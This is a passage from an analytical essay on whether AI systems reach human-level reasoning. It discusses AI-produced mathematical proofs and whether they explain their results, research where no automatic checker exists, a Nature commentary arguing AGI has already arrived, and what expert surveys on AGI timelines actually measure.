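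Another manuscript addresses Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can tell, for every equation of a certain type, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they could not find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's proof does not need such a definition. If the proof is right, the model found a way around the obstacle, as one would hope a good mathematician would. However, the proof relies on two other manuscripts from the release that nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

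### Whether the proofs explain anything

Chomsky and colleagues made explanation the mark of intelligence, so it matters whether these proofs explain their results or only establish them. A proof can establish a result without explaining it. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map by having a computer check nearly two thousand cases. Mathematicians came to accept the theorem, but many complained that the proof gave them no idea why it was true.

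In mathematics, an explanation usually identifies the features of a problem that make the result hold, so that a reader can tell what would happen if some of them changed. *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* did badly by this standard at first. Maynard told NPR that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the paper, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that it does not explain which parts are important and which are routine. One section does describe the physical mechanism, a swirl that stretches and speeds up, which is a kind of explanation but does not help much with the other 150 pages.

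The result on a special case of the Hodge conjecture has simplified the work of Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, but he does not know whether anyone understands the proof, according to 72news.ru, which cites the Financial Times.

The result about θ = ⅞ is the best counterexample, since experts have been able to follow it. The Riemann proof may become another. Terence Tao said in March that such a proof would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reproduces part of Alpöge's announcement, which describes such a connection. The proof adapts to the whole numbers an argument that mathematicians had used for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, replacing a step that has no obvious equivalent there. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof enormously. He supplied some of the central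 ideas, so the connection is not solely the model's work.

So far, models have produced new techniques and probably a few new ideas, but nobody has pointed to a concept from a model that reorganised a field as Newton's gravity did. Mathematicians usually recognise such concepts only after years of use, so it is early to expect one. Poor exposition is also a different failing from poor reasoning, since some great mathematicians wrote papers that their colleagues took years to understand.

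Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, pointed out that mathematicians also have to decide what the good conjectures are. People chose the problems in every case described here, so these results do not show whether machines can find worthwhile problems for themselves, which Deutsch doubts.

### Where no proof checker exists

Lean checks proofs automatically, so a system can produce thousands of arguments and keep one that works. Doctors and historians have no comparable way to check their reasoning. Automatic checking also helps in training, because a program can reward a model for a correct proof far more reliably than for sound judgement about a business plan. One might therefore expect models to be better at mathematics than at most other reasoning. Understanding AI raises the possibility that they could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle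 to plan a wedding.

Landgrebe and Smith could make the same point to defend their prediction that machines will fail on new material. An open problem is new material, but they call mathematics a logic system, and their argument is about complex systems. Penrose could use this reply less easily, because he singled out mathematical insight as the thing that computers lack.

In laboratory science, even establishing that a result is new is harder. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, part of the discovery was in the model's input. The enzyme was not on any public list of open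 problems, and no program could check who had worked out what. The case is weak evidence either way until somebody establishes what the model contributed.

Kirgis and colleagues more directly tested how AI agents do research without a proof checker in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, such as writing the code and running the experiments, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

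Two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge harshly when they have already answered the question in their own way. Human researchers also have a lot of work rejected. Even so, the agents succeeded at the parts that a program can check and failed at the part that required judgement about what was worth finding out. Training by reward would produce this pattern if it works best where results are easy to check. The pattern gives no reason to think that machines can't learn such judgement, since people also learn it from slow and unreliable feedback.

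### The claim that human-level intelligence is already here

In February 2026, before most of these results, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego. They argued that current language models already have general intelligence by any reasonable standard.

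They argue largely by rejecting requirements that people do not meet. No person knows every subject or avoids all errors, so general intelligence cannot require a machine to be universal or perfect. Nor does the machine have to work in a human way. It needs only competence across many areas, at sufficient depth. They argue that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and that we should apply the same standard to machines. By this standard, they think conversation, school subjects, competition mathematics and help with research together provide strong evidence.

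The commentary's argument about requirements is mostly right and fits the performance standard for human-level reasoning, but its evidence is easier to attack. One of its examples is a 2025 experiment in which judges talked to a person and a machine at once. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when researchers had told it to adopt a particular persona, and 36% of the time without the persona. The instruction cannot have made the model more intelligent, so the test must have largely measured its manner.

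A model's breadth also hides how uneven its abilities are. A person who could do competition mathematics would not usually subtract 15 eggs from a box of 12 without comment, as models did in Golsefid's tests. We infer a great deal about people from a few good answers because we know from long experience which human abilities go together. That experience does not carry over to machines, whose abilities are grouped differently. In the commentary's defense, one could reply that people have odd gaps too, as the card puzzle shows, and that a gap in one area does not cancel competence in many others. How many gaps are too many is partly a matter of definition.

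If the commentary is right, every version of the impossibility claim is false, but if it is wrong, that may only mean that the systems of early 2026 were not good enough.

### What the surveys asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result does not measure belief that AGI is impossible, although surveys of experts are often cited in this debate as if they did. The question was about only one method, so a respondent who expected AGI from another method within five years could have given the same answer. The meaning of "current approaches" has also changed, because most use of rewards to train models to write out long reasoning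 came after the survey.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050. The institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Most people don't meet that standard in even one occupation, so human-level reasoning could arrive well before the panel's date.

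Neither survey asked whether human-level machine reasoning is impossible in principle, but answers to the second limit what its respondents can consistently believe about it. Someone who gives an 80% chance to AGI by 2100 can give at most about 20% to its being impossible, apart from the chance that the panel will mistakenly agree that it has been achieved. That 20% also has to cover the chance that wars, bans, slow progress or endless disagreement about definitions will prevent the panel from agreeing by then.

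The forecast dates deserve limited trust. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, said that a week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035. The Forecasting Research Institute itself says that, judging by recent benchmark results, its median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress.

A survey of AI researchers is even weaker evidence on whether human-level machine reasoning is impossible in principle. They know which methods work today, but the claim depends on logic, physics and the theory of computation, and building AI systems gives them no special evidence about those. Their opinions do count indirectly. If there were a sound and well-known proof that no machine could reason at human level, many of them would have studied it, and it would be strange for the median expert to put the odds at four to one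 in favor of building such a machine this century.
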